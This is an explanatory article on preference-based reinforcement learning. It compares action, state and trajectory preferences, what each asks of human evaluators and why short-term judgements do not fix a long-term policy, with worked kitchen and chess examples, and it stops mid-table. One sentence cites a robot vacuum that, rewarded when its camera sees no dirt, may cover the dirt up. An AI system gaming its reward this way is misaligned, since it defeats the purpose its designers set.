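# Action, State and Trajectory Preferences: What They Ask of Human Evaluators and Why Short-Term and Long-Term Optimality Are Hard to Tell Apart

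## What are action, state and trajectory preferences?

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a machine through comparisons instead of scores. An evaluator, usually a person, looks at two options and picks the better one. A learning algorithm, called the learner, uses many such choices to work out how to behave. Action preferences compare actions available in the same situation, state preferences compare situations, and trajectory preferences compare whole courses of behaviour. The approach grew out of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Developers also use it, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, to fit language models to what people want.

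### A small decision problem

In a sequential decision problem, each choice changes the situation in which the next one is made. For example, suppose someone has a dirty pan after dinner and will want breakfast in the morning. They can wash the pan now, which takes five minutes, or leave it overnight, when the food will dry on and take fifteen minutes to scrub off. They can always have breakfast at a café instead, but that means a twenty-minute walk. If only lost time counts, the whole problem can be set out in a table.

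| State | Action | Reward (minutes) | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening, dirty pan | Wash | −5 | Morning, clean pan |
| Evening, dirty pan | Leave | 0 | Morning, crusted pan |
| Morning, clean pan | Cook | 0 | End |
| Morning, clean pan | Go out | −20 | End |
| Morning, crusted pan | Scrub and cook | −15 | End |
| Morning, crusted pan | Go out | −20 | End |

A state is everything about the present that affects what can happen next. An action leads from one state to another, and the transition model specifies which state it leads to. Here every transition is certain, but in general the model gives probabilities. If a housemate washed up one night in five, leaving the pan would lead to a clean pan with probability 0.2. The reward is a number attached to each step. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state (or gives each action a probability), and a trajectory is the resulting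 sequence of states and actions from start to end.

The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Many formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 1, the morning counts as much as the evening. Washing and then cooking has a return of −5, while leaving the pan and then scrubbing has a return of −15, so washing is better. With γ = 0.2, the fifteen minutes of scrubbing count as only three, so leaving the pan is better. The two plans tie at γ = 1/3. The best plan therefore depends on how much the future counts as well as on the rewards. The rest of the example uses γ = 1.

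Three further quantities describe how good things are in the long run. The state value V(s) is the return expected from state s onward under some policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the return expected after taking action a in state s and then following that policy. The advantage is the difference between them:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage measures how much better or worse the action is than what the policy would have done. A star marks the versions for an optimal policy, one that achieves the highest expected return from every state. In the kitchen, V* is 0 for the morning with a clean pan and −15 for the morning with a crusted one. In the evening, Q* is −5 for washing the pan and −15 for leaving it, so V* is −5. The optimal advantage is therefore 0 for washing and −10 for leaving. An optimal advantage is never positive, because no action has a higher Q* than the best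 one.

### Comparisons in place of rewards

The table works because minutes are easy to count, but in many tasks nobody knows what number to write. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) cites a cancer treatment study whose designers had to assign a number to a patient's death and chose −60. It also gives the example of football, where a corner is better than a throw-in and worse than a goal, but it is hard to say by how much. A badly chosen reward can also produce the wrong behavior. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera no longer detects dirt, and that may therefore cover the dirt up.

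The survey's remedy is to give the learner a set of comparisons instead of a reward function, while keeping the decision problem's states, actions, starting conditions, transitions and discount factor. Each comparison has the form "τ₁ ≻ τ₂", meaning "trajectory τ₁ is better than trajectory τ₂". The formalism treats every comparison as a random draw, since an evaluator can err and may answer the same question differently on another day. The learner then looks for a policy that makes the preferred trajectories likely and the others unlikely.

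Numerical rewards put all trajectories in a single order from worst to best, but comparisons need not. Fürnkranz and colleagues allow for pairs that the evaluator cannot rank, such as two courses of treatment of which one is more effective and the other less toxic. Many later methods rule out such pairs by assuming that the evaluator's answers reflect a single hidden score. Under that assumption, a reward function still exists, but the learner never observes it and has to infer it.

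### The three types

An action preference compares two actions in the same state. In the notation of Wirth and colleagues, a₁ ≻ₛ a₂ means that in state s the evaluator would rather see a₁ than a₂. For example, when a pan is dirty, an evaluator might prefer washing it to leaving it. This preference applies only to that state, so it does not imply that washing is also better when the pan is already clean.

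A state preference, s₁ ≻ s₂, ranks one situation above another. For example, an evaluator might prefer waking up to a clean pan over waking up to a crusted one. The preference doesn't specify how either situation came about or what anyone should do in it.

A trajectory preference, τ₁ ≻ τ₂, compares two courses of behaviour, such as washing up in the evening and cooking the next morning, against leaving the washing-up and scrubbing the next morning. In practice, evaluators often see only a short stretch of a trajectory, which researchers call a segment, or a clip when it is shown as video. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) use the same three categories in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* and report that trajectory preferences are the most common type.

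Formally the trajectory preference covers the other two, provided that very short trajectories are admissible. For actions the translation is immediate. The preference a₁ ≻ₛ a₂ becomes a preference between two trajectories of one step each:

(s, a₁) ≻ (s, a₂)

States take a little more work, because a state on its own contains no action. Wirth and colleagues read s₁ ≻ s₂ as the claim that some action in s₁ is better than everything one could do in s₂. The action in question is the optimal one, π*(s₁), so a single state preference turns into a whole set of trajectory preferences, one for each action available in the worse state:

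(s₁, π*(s₁)) ≻ (s₂, a₂) for every action a₂ available in s₂

Preferring the morning with the clean pan to the morning with the crusted one therefore means saying that cooking in the clean pan is better than scrubbing the crusted one, and also better than leaving the crusted one and going out.

Translating action and state preferences into trajectory preferences is useful for theory, because a result about trajectory preferences then extends to all three types. The translation is less helpful as a procedure for a learner, because it refers to the optimal policy, which the learner is trying to find. Also, a one-step trajectory such as (s, a₁) includes nothing that happens afterwards, so the notation doesn't show whether the evaluator considered what would follow.

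### Better at once or better in the end

Wirth and colleagues distinguish two standards by which an evaluator might judge an action. Under a short-term preference, the better action is the one with the higher immediate reward. Under a long-term preference, it is the one with the higher expected return. In the kitchen example, the two standards give opposite answers. Leaving the pan takes no time tonight and washing it takes five minutes, so a short-term evaluator prefers to leave it. A long-term evaluator compares the returns, −15 for leaving and −5 for washing, and prefers to wash. If the learner receives only "leave is better", it has no way to determine whether the evaluator ignored the morning or expected it to be easy.

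State preferences have the same ambiguity. In the long term, the morning with a clean pan is better than the evening with a dirty one, with a value of 0 against −5. In the short term, the evaluator should be indifferent, because each state offers an action with no immediate penalty (cooking in the morning, leaving the pan in the evening). Under the translation above, the long-term preference for the morning holds against both evening actions, but the short-term preference fails against one of them.

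The ambiguity largely disappears when evaluators compare complete trajectories, because there are no later consequences for them to include or leave out. It returns when they see only a segment. For example, if two clips end at bedtime, one with five minutes of washing and one with none, whether the clip without washing looks better depends on whether the evaluator considers what happens afterwards.

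A long-term preference is also incomplete unless it specifies how the person will behave afterwards, because the expected return depends on that behavior. Suppose the person in the kitchen goes out for breakfast every day, whatever the state of the pan. Under that policy, washing the pan leads to a return of −25 and leaving it to a return of −20, so leaving it is better even in the long run. Two evaluators who both look ahead can therefore disagree without either making a mistake, if one assumes the best possible behavior afterwards and the other assumes the person's usual behavior.

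### Two kinds of chess mark

Chess annotators have judged both actions and states for decades. They mark moves with symbols that range from "??" for a blunder, through "?" for a bad move and "?!" for a dubious one, to "!" for a good move and "!!" for an excellent one. They use other symbols for positions, ranging from a decisive advantage for White through equal chances to a decisive advantage for Black, with an extra symbol for "unclear". Fürnkranz and colleagues use annotated chess to motivate their framework, noting that chess programs based on reinforcement learning had trained only on games against themselves and had not used annotated games.

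Both sets of marks convert easily into preferences. In the game that the paper reproduces, the commentator marks Black's thirteenth move, a queen move, with "?" and gives two alternatives, a pawn advance marked "?!" and a knight capture marked "??". A learner can infer that the pawn advance is better than the queen move, and that the queen move is better than the capture. These action preferences hold only for this position. The position marks allow comparisons between positions, even from different games. For White, any position in which White "has the upper hand" is preferable to any in which White is merely "better". Neither set provides a quantity, such as the share of games that White goes on to win from a position with a given mark.

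The two sets of marks are correlated, since good moves tend to lead to good positions, but they don't carry the same information. Fürnkranz and colleagues give two cases in which they differ. A player in serious trouble may find the only move that avoids immediate loss, which is an excellent move even though it leaves the player in a bad position. If another player overlooks a checkmate and makes some other reasonable move, that move is bad, but the resulting position is still good.

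State values and advantages quantify this difference. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and each position's value is its expected score against a particular opponent, using invented numbers. In the first case, the saving move leads to a position worth 0.3, and every other move loses. The position before the move was therefore also worth 0.3, so the saving move has an optimal advantage of 0 and every other move has one of −0.3. In the second case, checkmate was available, so the position before the move was worth 1. The move played leads to a position worth 0.8, so its advantage is −0.2. The first player therefore made the better decision despite ending up in a much worse position.

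A position mark roughly tracks V, and a move mark roughly tracks the advantage. But an optimal advantage can never exceed zero, so "!!" cannot stand for an especially high one. It presumably reflects how much worse the alternatives were, or how hard the move was to find. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe the position mark as a judgement of the sequence of moves that led there, and the move mark as a judgement of what can be expected from that point on. But a "decisive advantage" is also a forecast of how the game will end, so comparing the position mark with V seems fair. Both kinds of mark are long-term judgements. So even when evaluators are not short-sighted, a learner that treats their judgements of actions as judgements of states will draw wrong conclusions.

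### From hidden rewards to predicted choices

To learn from comparisons, the learner needs a preference model: an assumption about how likely an evaluator with given hidden rewards is to pick one option over the other. The usual choice goes back to the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, a statistical method for turning pairwise contests into scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied it to video clips one to two seconds long, taken from Atari games and simulated robots. For each clip, add up the hidden rewards of its steps. This sum is the partial return, written R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second. The probability that the evaluator prefers the first clip is then

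P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in partial return between the two clips. The probability is one half when the partial returns are equal, and it approaches 1 as the first clip's partial return increases relative to the second's. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the chance that one beats the other.

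With time counted in units of five minutes, the complete kitchen trajectory of washing and cooking has a sum of −1, and that of leaving and scrubbing has a sum of −3. The difference is 2, and 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) is about 0.88, so the model predicts that an evaluator will prefer the washing trajectory in about 88 of 100 comparisons.

The choice of unit affects the prediction. In minutes, the difference would be 10 and the predicted probability above 0.9999, which implies a near-perfect evaluator. The scale of the rewards therefore also reflects how consistently the evaluator chooses. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the prediction when both clips have the same number of steps, so Christiano and colleagues normalize the learned rewards to an average of zero. They also include a 10 per cent chance that the evaluator answers at random, on the grounds that people make mistakes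 even when the difference is obvious. This lowers the predicted probability from 0.88 to about 0.84.

The learner uses the formula to infer the reward function from the evaluator's choices. It starts with a guess at the function, computes the probability that guess implies for each choice, and adjusts the guess to make the choices more probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice. In the example, the penalty is about 0.13 if the evaluator picked the washing trajectory, as predicted, and about 2.13 if the evaluator picked the other one, so unexpected choices change the estimate most. While this fitting runs in Christiano and colleagues' system, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the current reward estimate, and the evaluator receives new pairs of clips of that policy's behaviour.

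The formula assumes that only rewards inside the segment matter, so anything the segment leads to afterwards has no influence on the predicted choice. With one-step segments, the sums in the kitchen example become −1 for washing the pan and 0 for leaving it, and the model predicts that the evaluator will prefer leaving it about 73 per cent of the time. That is right for a short-term evaluator but wrong for one who is thinking ahead to breakfast. According to *SP3O* (2026), most existing work still makes this assumption. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) challenges it and proposes regret, the expected return that a segment's actions give up compared with optimal ones, as a better account of what people compare.

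### Where the three types appear today

Robotics research mainly asks people to compare trajectories and segments. For tests on a real robot arm, *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had a person compare pairs of video clips. It used only five labelled pairs for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer, and the method generated further labels itself. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) show people two full trajectories but don't ask the usual question of which is better overall. They argue that this question has no clear answer if one robot is faster and the other safer, so their evaluators name the qualities that matter and compare the trajectories on each. This problem is separate from the one about time, and a comparison can have both.

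State preferences now often come from a model instead of a person. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the learner explores a simulated environment and stores images of it. It then sends random pairs of these images, with a written description of the goal, to a model that handles images and text. The model's answers are used to train a function that scores states.

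Action preferences are common wherever a system can offer alternatives at a single point. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) gives the example of a recommendation page that shows a user two items. The user's current context is the state, the click is the comparison, and the pair shown can affect the next context. In mathematical reasoning, the Step-DPO method compares two candidate next steps that follow the same correct beginning of a solution. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) explains that this directs the training signal at the first wrong step, whereas comparing complete solutions would also cover the long correct stretch they may share. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) uses the same format for simulated characters, pairing an output that a person accepted with one the same person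 rejected in the same context.

The type of a preference depends on what counts as a step, as conversations with language models show. If a step is a word, a reply is a trajectory, and choosing between two replies is a trajectory preference. If a step is a turn in the conversation, the same reply is a single action, the conversation so far is the state, and the same choice is an action preference whose consequences lie in turns not yet written. When a step is a turn, most of the available data consists of action preferences. *MUSIC* (2025) notes that widely used preference datasets consist largely of single-turn pairs, or of longer conversations that differ only in the final turn. *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations that mix text and images, is an exception because it includes human preferences for both individual turns and whole conversations.

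## What does each kind of comparison ask of the evaluator?

In every kind of comparison, the evaluator picks one of two options, but the work needed to choose varies. An evaluator comparing actions has little to view but may have to think far ahead, while one comparing whole trajectories has much more to view and little to predict. The type of comparison also determines how much the learner still has to work out from the answer.

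### What the evaluator must know, predict and watch

In the kitchen example, an evaluator who compares washing the pan with leaving it sees only a dirty pan and two possible actions. To judge which is better in the short term, they only need to know that washing takes five minutes and that lost time is what counts. For a long-term judgment, they also need to know that food dries overnight and then takes fifteen minutes to scrub off, and how the person in the kitchen will behave the next morning. They then have to predict the future that follows each action and compare the two.

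A comparison between two states, such as a morning with a clean pan and a morning with a crusted one, also shows the evaluator very little, perhaps two photographs. The night is over, so they don't have to foresee the drying. They still have to predict what will happen in each kitchen, without being told which action comes next. To value the crusted morning correctly at −15, they have to notice that scrubbing (−15) is better than walking to the café (−20).

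An evaluator who compares complete trajectories doesn't need to predict what happens later. They need to know that lost time matters, but they don't need to know anything about dried food, because the recording shows the crusted pan. But they have to watch two recordings, each covering an evening and a morning, remember the first while watching the second, and weigh five minutes at night against fifteen after waking up. Similarly, to compare conversations with a language model, they have to read two transcripts from start to finish, and some consequences may still appear only after the conversation ends.

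Seeing the outcome also helps less when chance affects it. Suppose again that a housemate washes up one night in five. An evaluator who watches one of those nights sees a return of 0 for leaving the pan and −5 for washing it, and rightly prefers the recording in which the housemate washed it. But the expected return of leaving the pan is −12, so leaving it is still the worse plan. To give a long-term action preference, the evaluator has to average over such possibilities in their head. With trajectory preferences, the learner has to do the averaging, which takes many recordings.

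### An argued ranking

Wirth and colleagues rank the three types by difficulty for the evaluator. They consider action preferences the most demanding, because the evaluator has to be familiar with the long-term outcome of each action. State preferences are slightly easier in their view because the evaluator doesn't have to compare actions, though the evaluator must still estimate what the policy will achieve from each state. They call trajectory preferences "arguably the least demanding", because the evaluator can judge the outcome directly. For instance, the evaluator can see that one robot arm moves jerkily towards its goal and another moves straight, or can look for states already known to be good.

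The order of difficulty is roughly reversed for the learner. If it knows the preferred long-term action in every state, it only has to take that action. If it knows the preferred states, it also needs to know which actions lead to them. With a trajectory preference, it has to work out which of many steps led to the judgement, a problem called credit assignment.

Wirth and colleagues infer this order from what each type requires and offer no timings or error rates for it, but other researchers have repeated it. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) describe feedback on trajectories as "much less demanding", again because the evaluator can judge outcomes directly. They later note that although comparing trajectories spares people from judging every step, watching two trajectories could take more time or mental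 effort per answer. They also see no easy way to choose the length, since short trajectories allow detailed feedback but require more questions. They suggest letting evaluators adjust the length themselves or having the learner adapt it.

The claim that states are easier to compare than actions seems the weakest part of the ranking. The optimal value of a state is the value of the best action in it, so an evaluator who judges states properly has to compare actions in two different situations. In an action comparison, both futures start from the same point, and whatever they have in common cancels out. States may still be easier to compare in a familiar domain, where people have learned shortcuts. A chess player can count the pieces and see that White is winning without finding White's next move. A person comparing two postures of an unfamiliar robot probably has no such shortcut.

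The claim that foresight is hard has somewhat better support, though that too comes mainly from practitioners' observations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a format called inter-temporal preferences, in which evaluators mark moments within a single recording as better or worse than others. It warns that people may then concentrate on short-term actions that are easy to judge and fail to convey what they want in the longer term. If that happens, evaluators asked a question that requires foresight may quickly answer an easier one instead, and neither the time per query nor their own sense of effort would reveal the substitution. Developers can reduce the need for foresight by showing evaluators rollouts of what follows each action, but evaluators must then watch some of what they would otherwise have predicted.

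### Clip length and evaluation time

Few systems have people watch complete trajectories, because doing so takes a lot of time. If each trajectory lasts one minute, watching two in turn takes two minutes and produces one answer. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues compared clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds per query on average, so they could have given 24 to 40 answers in two minutes. At that pace, the 700 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues collected for a simulated robot task take between 35 and 60 minutes.

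Christiano and colleagues, who had people compare short clips, contrast their approach with earlier work by Akrour and others, who had people compare whole trajectories. Christiano's team gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time, so each clip comparison must have taken less than a tenth as long on average. The earlier experiments used different and much simpler tasks, so this gives only a rough idea of how much time shorter viewing saves.

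Evaluators needed a while to understand the situation in even very short clips, but for longer clips, evaluation time grew roughly in proportion to length. Christiano and colleagues tried to choose the shortest length at which this proportional relationship held. Below that length, cutting a clip in half removes half of what the evaluator sees but saves hardly any time.

They also found that longer clips were more helpful per clip and less helpful per frame. One judgement on a 25-frame clip, for example, teaches the learner more than one judgement on a single frame, but less than 25 judgements on single frames. Evaluators cannot answer 25 single-frame questions in the time that one clip takes, because they have to work out what is happening in each new question. Christiano and colleagues report that people compare short clips nearly as fast as individual states, so comparing clips gives the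 learner more information for the evaluator's time.

To test this from the learner's side, they trained on the simulated robot tasks with one-step segments. Performance differed greatly from training with clips, and they concluded that single frames would need significantly more comparisons to reach the same results. They left out the Atari games because the learner's reward estimate there depends on several consecutive frames.

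In that experiment, a program made the comparisons instead of a person. It supplied 700 answers per run, always choosing the option with the higher true reward, and the results are averages over five runs. The test therefore measures how much a learner gains from each correct answer about a frame or a clip. It does not measure which of the two people find easier to judge. The gap would probably have been wider with human evaluators, because the rewards in these tasks depend partly on speed, which the program can read directly but a person cannot see in a still image. In Atari games, Christiano and colleagues observed that longer clips were often easier to compare than single frames because they give more context.

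Even a clip can give an evaluator too little context. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that its method failed to learn to beat the first level of the Atari game Qbert when real people supplied the comparisons, and suggests this may be because short clips of the game are confusing and hard to evaluate. A clip length that works for a walking robot may therefore be too short for a game in which the point of a move becomes clear only later.

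Clips are also harder to compare when they start in different situations, a problem that doesn't arise in the kitchen example because both plans start from the same evening. Christiano and colleagues could not reset their systems to a chosen state, so their two clips generally began differently. If one racing car starts on open road and the other starts stuck behind traffic, the evaluator has to decide whether to reward the better position or the better driving. Wirth and colleagues considered this a serious problem and knew of no algorithm that could handle preferences between trajectories with different starting states. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it makes the answers harder to interpret, but their learners still improved, with evaluators who knew nothing about the algorithm.

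Their evaluators could also rate two clips as equally good or say they couldn't compare them. The system recorded a tie as an even split between the clips and dropped the incomparable pairs from the data. This is reasonable for training, but the learner never trains on the most difficult comparisons. To measure how demanding a type of comparison is, researchers would have to count the incomparable pairs separately for each type and clip length.

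### What researchers have measured

Most studies that measure evaluators' effort compare feedback formats, such as comparisons, ratings and demonstrations, but do not compare actions, states and trajectories. They are still useful because they show how much effort it takes to watch and judge a piece of behaviour.

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023), 20 participants either compared pairs of clips or rated single clips in classes such as "bad" and "good". They gave about 14 ratings per minute but 8.7 comparisons, and took longest over pairs of similar clips. They found rating less demanding and less frustrating than comparing.

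Each comparison involved two clips, however, so participants got through about 17 clips per minute when comparing and 14 when rating. The extra time per comparison therefore seems to come from having twice as much to watch, and there is no sign in these figures that choosing between two clips is harder than rating one. But the slow answers on similar pairs show that a comparison can be difficult even when each clip is easy to understand.

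These results fit poorly with the usual view that comparisons are easier than ratings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes pairwise comparisons as generally easier to provide, and Christiano and colleagues chose them because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. The results and this view can both be right, since White and colleagues' rates measure difficulty only by speed, and a person can rate quickly but still change what they mean by "good" from one rating to the next.

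Rating scales can vary a lot between people. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) introduced R4, a method that learns from ratings of single trajectory segments. In a small user study, they asked eight participants to give 100 ratings in one or both of two simulated tasks, Reacher (a robot arm) and Hopper (a one-legged robot). Participants chose how many rating classes to use, and the number ranged from 4 to 12. Some put only one segment in a class.

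Afterwards they filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task felt. On a scale from 1 to 7, overall workload averaged 2.05, mental demand 2.29 and physical demand 1.57. Kharyal and colleagues take these low scores as evidence that rating is a feasible way to collect feedback. The scores show that rating 100 short segments is not exhausting, but nobody in the study compared pairs, judged single actions or watched complete trajectories of different lengths, so we can't conclude that rating is easier than those tasks. Contractors who judge several thousand segments may also feel differently from eight people who rate 100.

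Participants also often gave different ratings to segments that earned similar rewards in the simulation. Kharyal and colleagues see this as a sign that people care about things the built-in reward omits, but it could equally be inconsistency. Asking each participant to rate some segments twice would help distinguish these explanations, and the same check would be useful for comparisons of actions and states.

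Preferences take less physical effort than demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compared the workload scores of 12 people who answered a robot's preference queries with those of 12 people from an earlier study who had corrected a robot by moving its arm by hand. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for the queries and 31.7 for the corrections, and overall workload was also lower for the queries. The study found no evidence that answering queries took more mental effort, but with two separate groups of 12, only a large difference would have been likely to show up.

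The same 12 participants answered queries with and without an explanation, and the explanation significantly reduced their workload. This suggests that part of the effort goes into understanding what a query is about. In an earlier robot study, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), one user of a system that combined demonstrations with preference queries also found it "tricky to understand/infer" what the queries were asking. Several others complained about the wait of about 45 seconds while the system generated each query. Users preferred this system to one that learned only from demonstrations, but they did not rate it as easier to use. So a trajectory comparison that takes a few seconds to answer may occupy the evaluator for most of a minute, and an account of what the comparison demands in principle leaves out the wait.

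None of these studies compare action, state and trajectory preferences on the same task. Testing Wirth and colleagues' ranking would require that comparison, with the same evaluators and a known correct answer, so that quick mistakes would not be taken as signs that a question was easy. Research practice is poorly suited to such a test. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of preference-based methods published from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms were tested with people other than their authors.

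### What the learner gets for the effort

An answer that takes the evaluator more effort may still be worth having if it gives the learner more information. A single comparison carries at most one bit, and a rating with five classes carries at most 2.3 bits. White and colleagues add that an evaluator cannot use a comparison to say that both options are bad. How useful an answer is to the learner also depends on what the answer is about.

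Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six types of feedback in ten simulated environments: six tasks with moving robots, one with a robot arm and three with cars on a road. Four of the types concern stretches of behaviour:

- ratings of a segment from 1 to 10
- comparisons between two segments
- demonstrations of good behaviour
- corrections, which replace a given segment with a better one

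The other two concern groups of similar state-action pairs, regardless of the trajectory they came from. A "description" is a score for one group, and a "descriptive preference" is a judgment of which of two groups is better. For each environment, Metz and colleagues generated five datasets, each with 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps or 10,000 groups. They trained a reward function on each type of feedback, then trained a policy on that reward function and measured the policy's true reward.

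Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally led to the best policies, although demonstrations did better in a swimming task. In three environments, policies trained with some types of feedback performed as well as the well-trained reference policies. In others, including the swimming task, the learned rewards were clearly worse than the true one. When Metz and colleagues added errors to the feedback, descriptions held up well, while reward functions learned from ratings and segment comparisons lost more of their agreement with the true reward. They conclude that the results challenge the assumption that comparisons are better than other types of feedback.

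A descriptive preference is the closest of the six to an action or state preference, because it covers a single step and nothing after it. One-step judgements therefore seem to have been more useful to the learner than judgements of 50 steps, the opposite of what Christiano and colleagues found with single frames. The amount of feedback may explain part of this. Christiano and colleagues used 700 answers, while Metz and colleagues used 10,000, which would take a person 8 to 14 hours at the contractors' pace. Another reason may be that each group summarises many similar steps, whereas a frame shows only one.

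More importantly, all the feedback in this experiment was simulated. A program derived the ratings and comparisons from the true reward, and took the demonstrations and corrections from trained policies. For the descriptions, it looked up the average reward of each group. A person would have to judge how good it is, on average, for a robot to have roughly these joint angles while applying roughly these forces. People would presumably find this judgement the hardest, and the simulation avoids it. Metz and colleagues also assume comparable levels of error for the different types of feedback, but an account of evaluators' effort needs to establish how those levels differ. They leave tests with real human feedback to future work.

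They do acknowledge that descriptions are hard to collect from people, and point to one possible solution. In *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022) show the evaluator an interactive map of the states and let them label whole regions at once instead of making many separate comparisons. In some simple simulated robot tasks, this greatly improved the resulting behaviour for the same amount of labelling time. The effort a state comparison takes therefore depends heavily on the interface, not just on how the comparison is defined.

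Another way to measure what the learner gets is to ask which reward functions remain possible after the evaluator has answered. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use this approach to compare types of feedback mathematically. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights w. If Φ(τ) stands for the discounted total of each feature along a trajectory τ, then the answer "τ₁ is better than τ₂" rules out all weights that violate

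w · (Φ(τ₁) − Φ(τ₂)) ≥ 0

The weights consistent with every answer form the feasible region, and a smaller region leaves less ambiguity. Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons leave a strictly smaller region than unlimited demonstrations do. They prove the same for corrections and for emergency stops, where a person halts the machine partway through.

The kitchen shows why comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations. Let x be the cost of a minute at the sink and y the cost of a minute's walk. The learner doesn't know that both equal 1. Four plans are possible from the evening onward:

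| Plan | Cost |
|---|---|
| Wash, then cook | 5x |
| Leave, then scrub and cook | 15x |
| Leave, then go out | 20y |
| Wash, then go out | 5x + 20y |

If a person demonstrates the best plan, washing and then cooking, the learner can infer that 5x is no greater than any other cost in the table, so neither x nor y is negative and x is at most 4y. Repeating the demonstration adds no information. An evaluator who compares plans can also say that leaving the pan and scrubbing it is better than leaving it and going out, which means that 15x ≤ 20y, so x is at most about 1.33y. No demonstration from the evening reveals this, because neither of those plans is the best one.

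The difference matters once the situation changes. A learner that settles on x = 3y reproduces the demonstration perfectly. But if it starts a day with a crusted pan, it will compare a scrubbing cost of 45y with a walking cost of 20y and go to the café, although scrubbing is better.

The example also shows why the result reverses when feedback is scarce. One demonstration gives the learner three inequalities, while one comparison gives it only one. When Larian and colleagues allowed five queries of each type in a small grid world, demonstrations left the least ambiguity. Similarly, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports that adding demonstrations to preferences typically halved the human time needed to reach the same level of performance.

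The proofs for unlimited feedback assume an evaluator who never makes a mistake, answers as many questions as necessary, and can rank any two trajectories, even if they start in different states. The contractors, who needed several seconds for a clip and sometimes couldn't compare two of them, were far from meeting these assumptions. The choice of pairs matters as well. In a second grid world with lava, Larian and colleagues found that emergency stops taught the learner more than comparisons when they drew the queries at random. Two random trajectories rarely differ in whether they touch the lava, so an evaluator can work hard comparing them and still tell the learner almost nothing.

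The table below combines the demands on both sides. Only the time for clips was measured, and the other entries follow from what each question requires.

| Type of comparison | What the evaluator must know | Effort for the evaluator | Work left to the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, short-term | The goal and the immediate effects | Little to watch and nothing to predict | Working out the long-term consequences, which the answers leave open |
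| Actions, long-term | The goal, how the environment responds, and the later policy | Little to watch, but two futures to predict from the same state | Extending the answers to states nobody asked about |
| States, long-term | The goal, how the environment responds, and the later policy | Little to watch, but a future to predict from each state, including its first action | Finding actions that lead to the preferred states |
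| Complete trajectories | The goal | Watching or reading both in full, remembering them, and weighing many events | Credit assignment, and separating good choices from luck |
| Clips | The goal, and also the environment and later policy if the evaluator thinks past the end | About 3–5 seconds per pair of 1–2 second clips, plus any prediction | Credit assignment over fewer steps, and working out whether the evaluator thought past the end |

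## Why do short-term preferences not determine a long-term policy?

Short-term action preferences require little of the evaluator, but a learner cannot always use them to work out a long-term policy. Learners often know, or can find out, which action leads to which state, so a learner could collect short-term preferences in every state, treat them as information about immediate rewards, and use those rewards to plan ahead. A small example shows that this can fail even if the evaluator answers every possible question correctly.

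### Two tasks with the same answers

The example starts in a state s with two available actions. Going left gives a reward of 2 and leads to state L, where the only action gives a reward of 0 and ends the task. Going right gives a reward of 0 and leads to state R, where the available actions are x and y, both of which end the task. Rewards are not discounted.

In Task 1, x gives a reward of 5 and y gives 0. Going right and choosing x returns 5, while going left returns 2, so right is the best first action. In Task 2, x gives a reward of only 1 and everything else stays the same. Going right then returns at most 1, so left is the best first action.

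A short-term evaluator gives the same answers in both tasks. In state s, they prefer left, which gives an immediate reward of 2, to right, which gives 0. In state R, they prefer x to y. State L has only one action, so there is nothing to compare. Even with all these answers, a learner can't tell which task it faces. Going left yields 3 less in total than going right in Task 1, while going right yields 1 less than going left in Task 2.

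In the kitchen example, too, a short-term evaluator would give the same answers if scrubbing took four minutes instead of fifteen, but the five minutes of washing up in the evening would then no longer be worthwhile.

Wirth and colleagues explain that a short-term action preference is valid only in the state where it was given, so the learner cannot weigh preferences from different states against each other. In the example, the evaluator has compared left with right and x with y, but the learner would need a comparison of left with x to choose a first action.

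### What graded answers add

The learner can learn more from the evaluator if it observes how strongly they prefer one action to another. Under the logistic preference model, how often the evaluator gives each answer to a repeated question indicates the size of the difference in reward. The table shows the model's predictions for both tasks, and for a third in which x has a reward of 1 and y has a reward of −4.

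| Task | x pays | y pays | Evaluator picks left over right | Evaluator picks x over y | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
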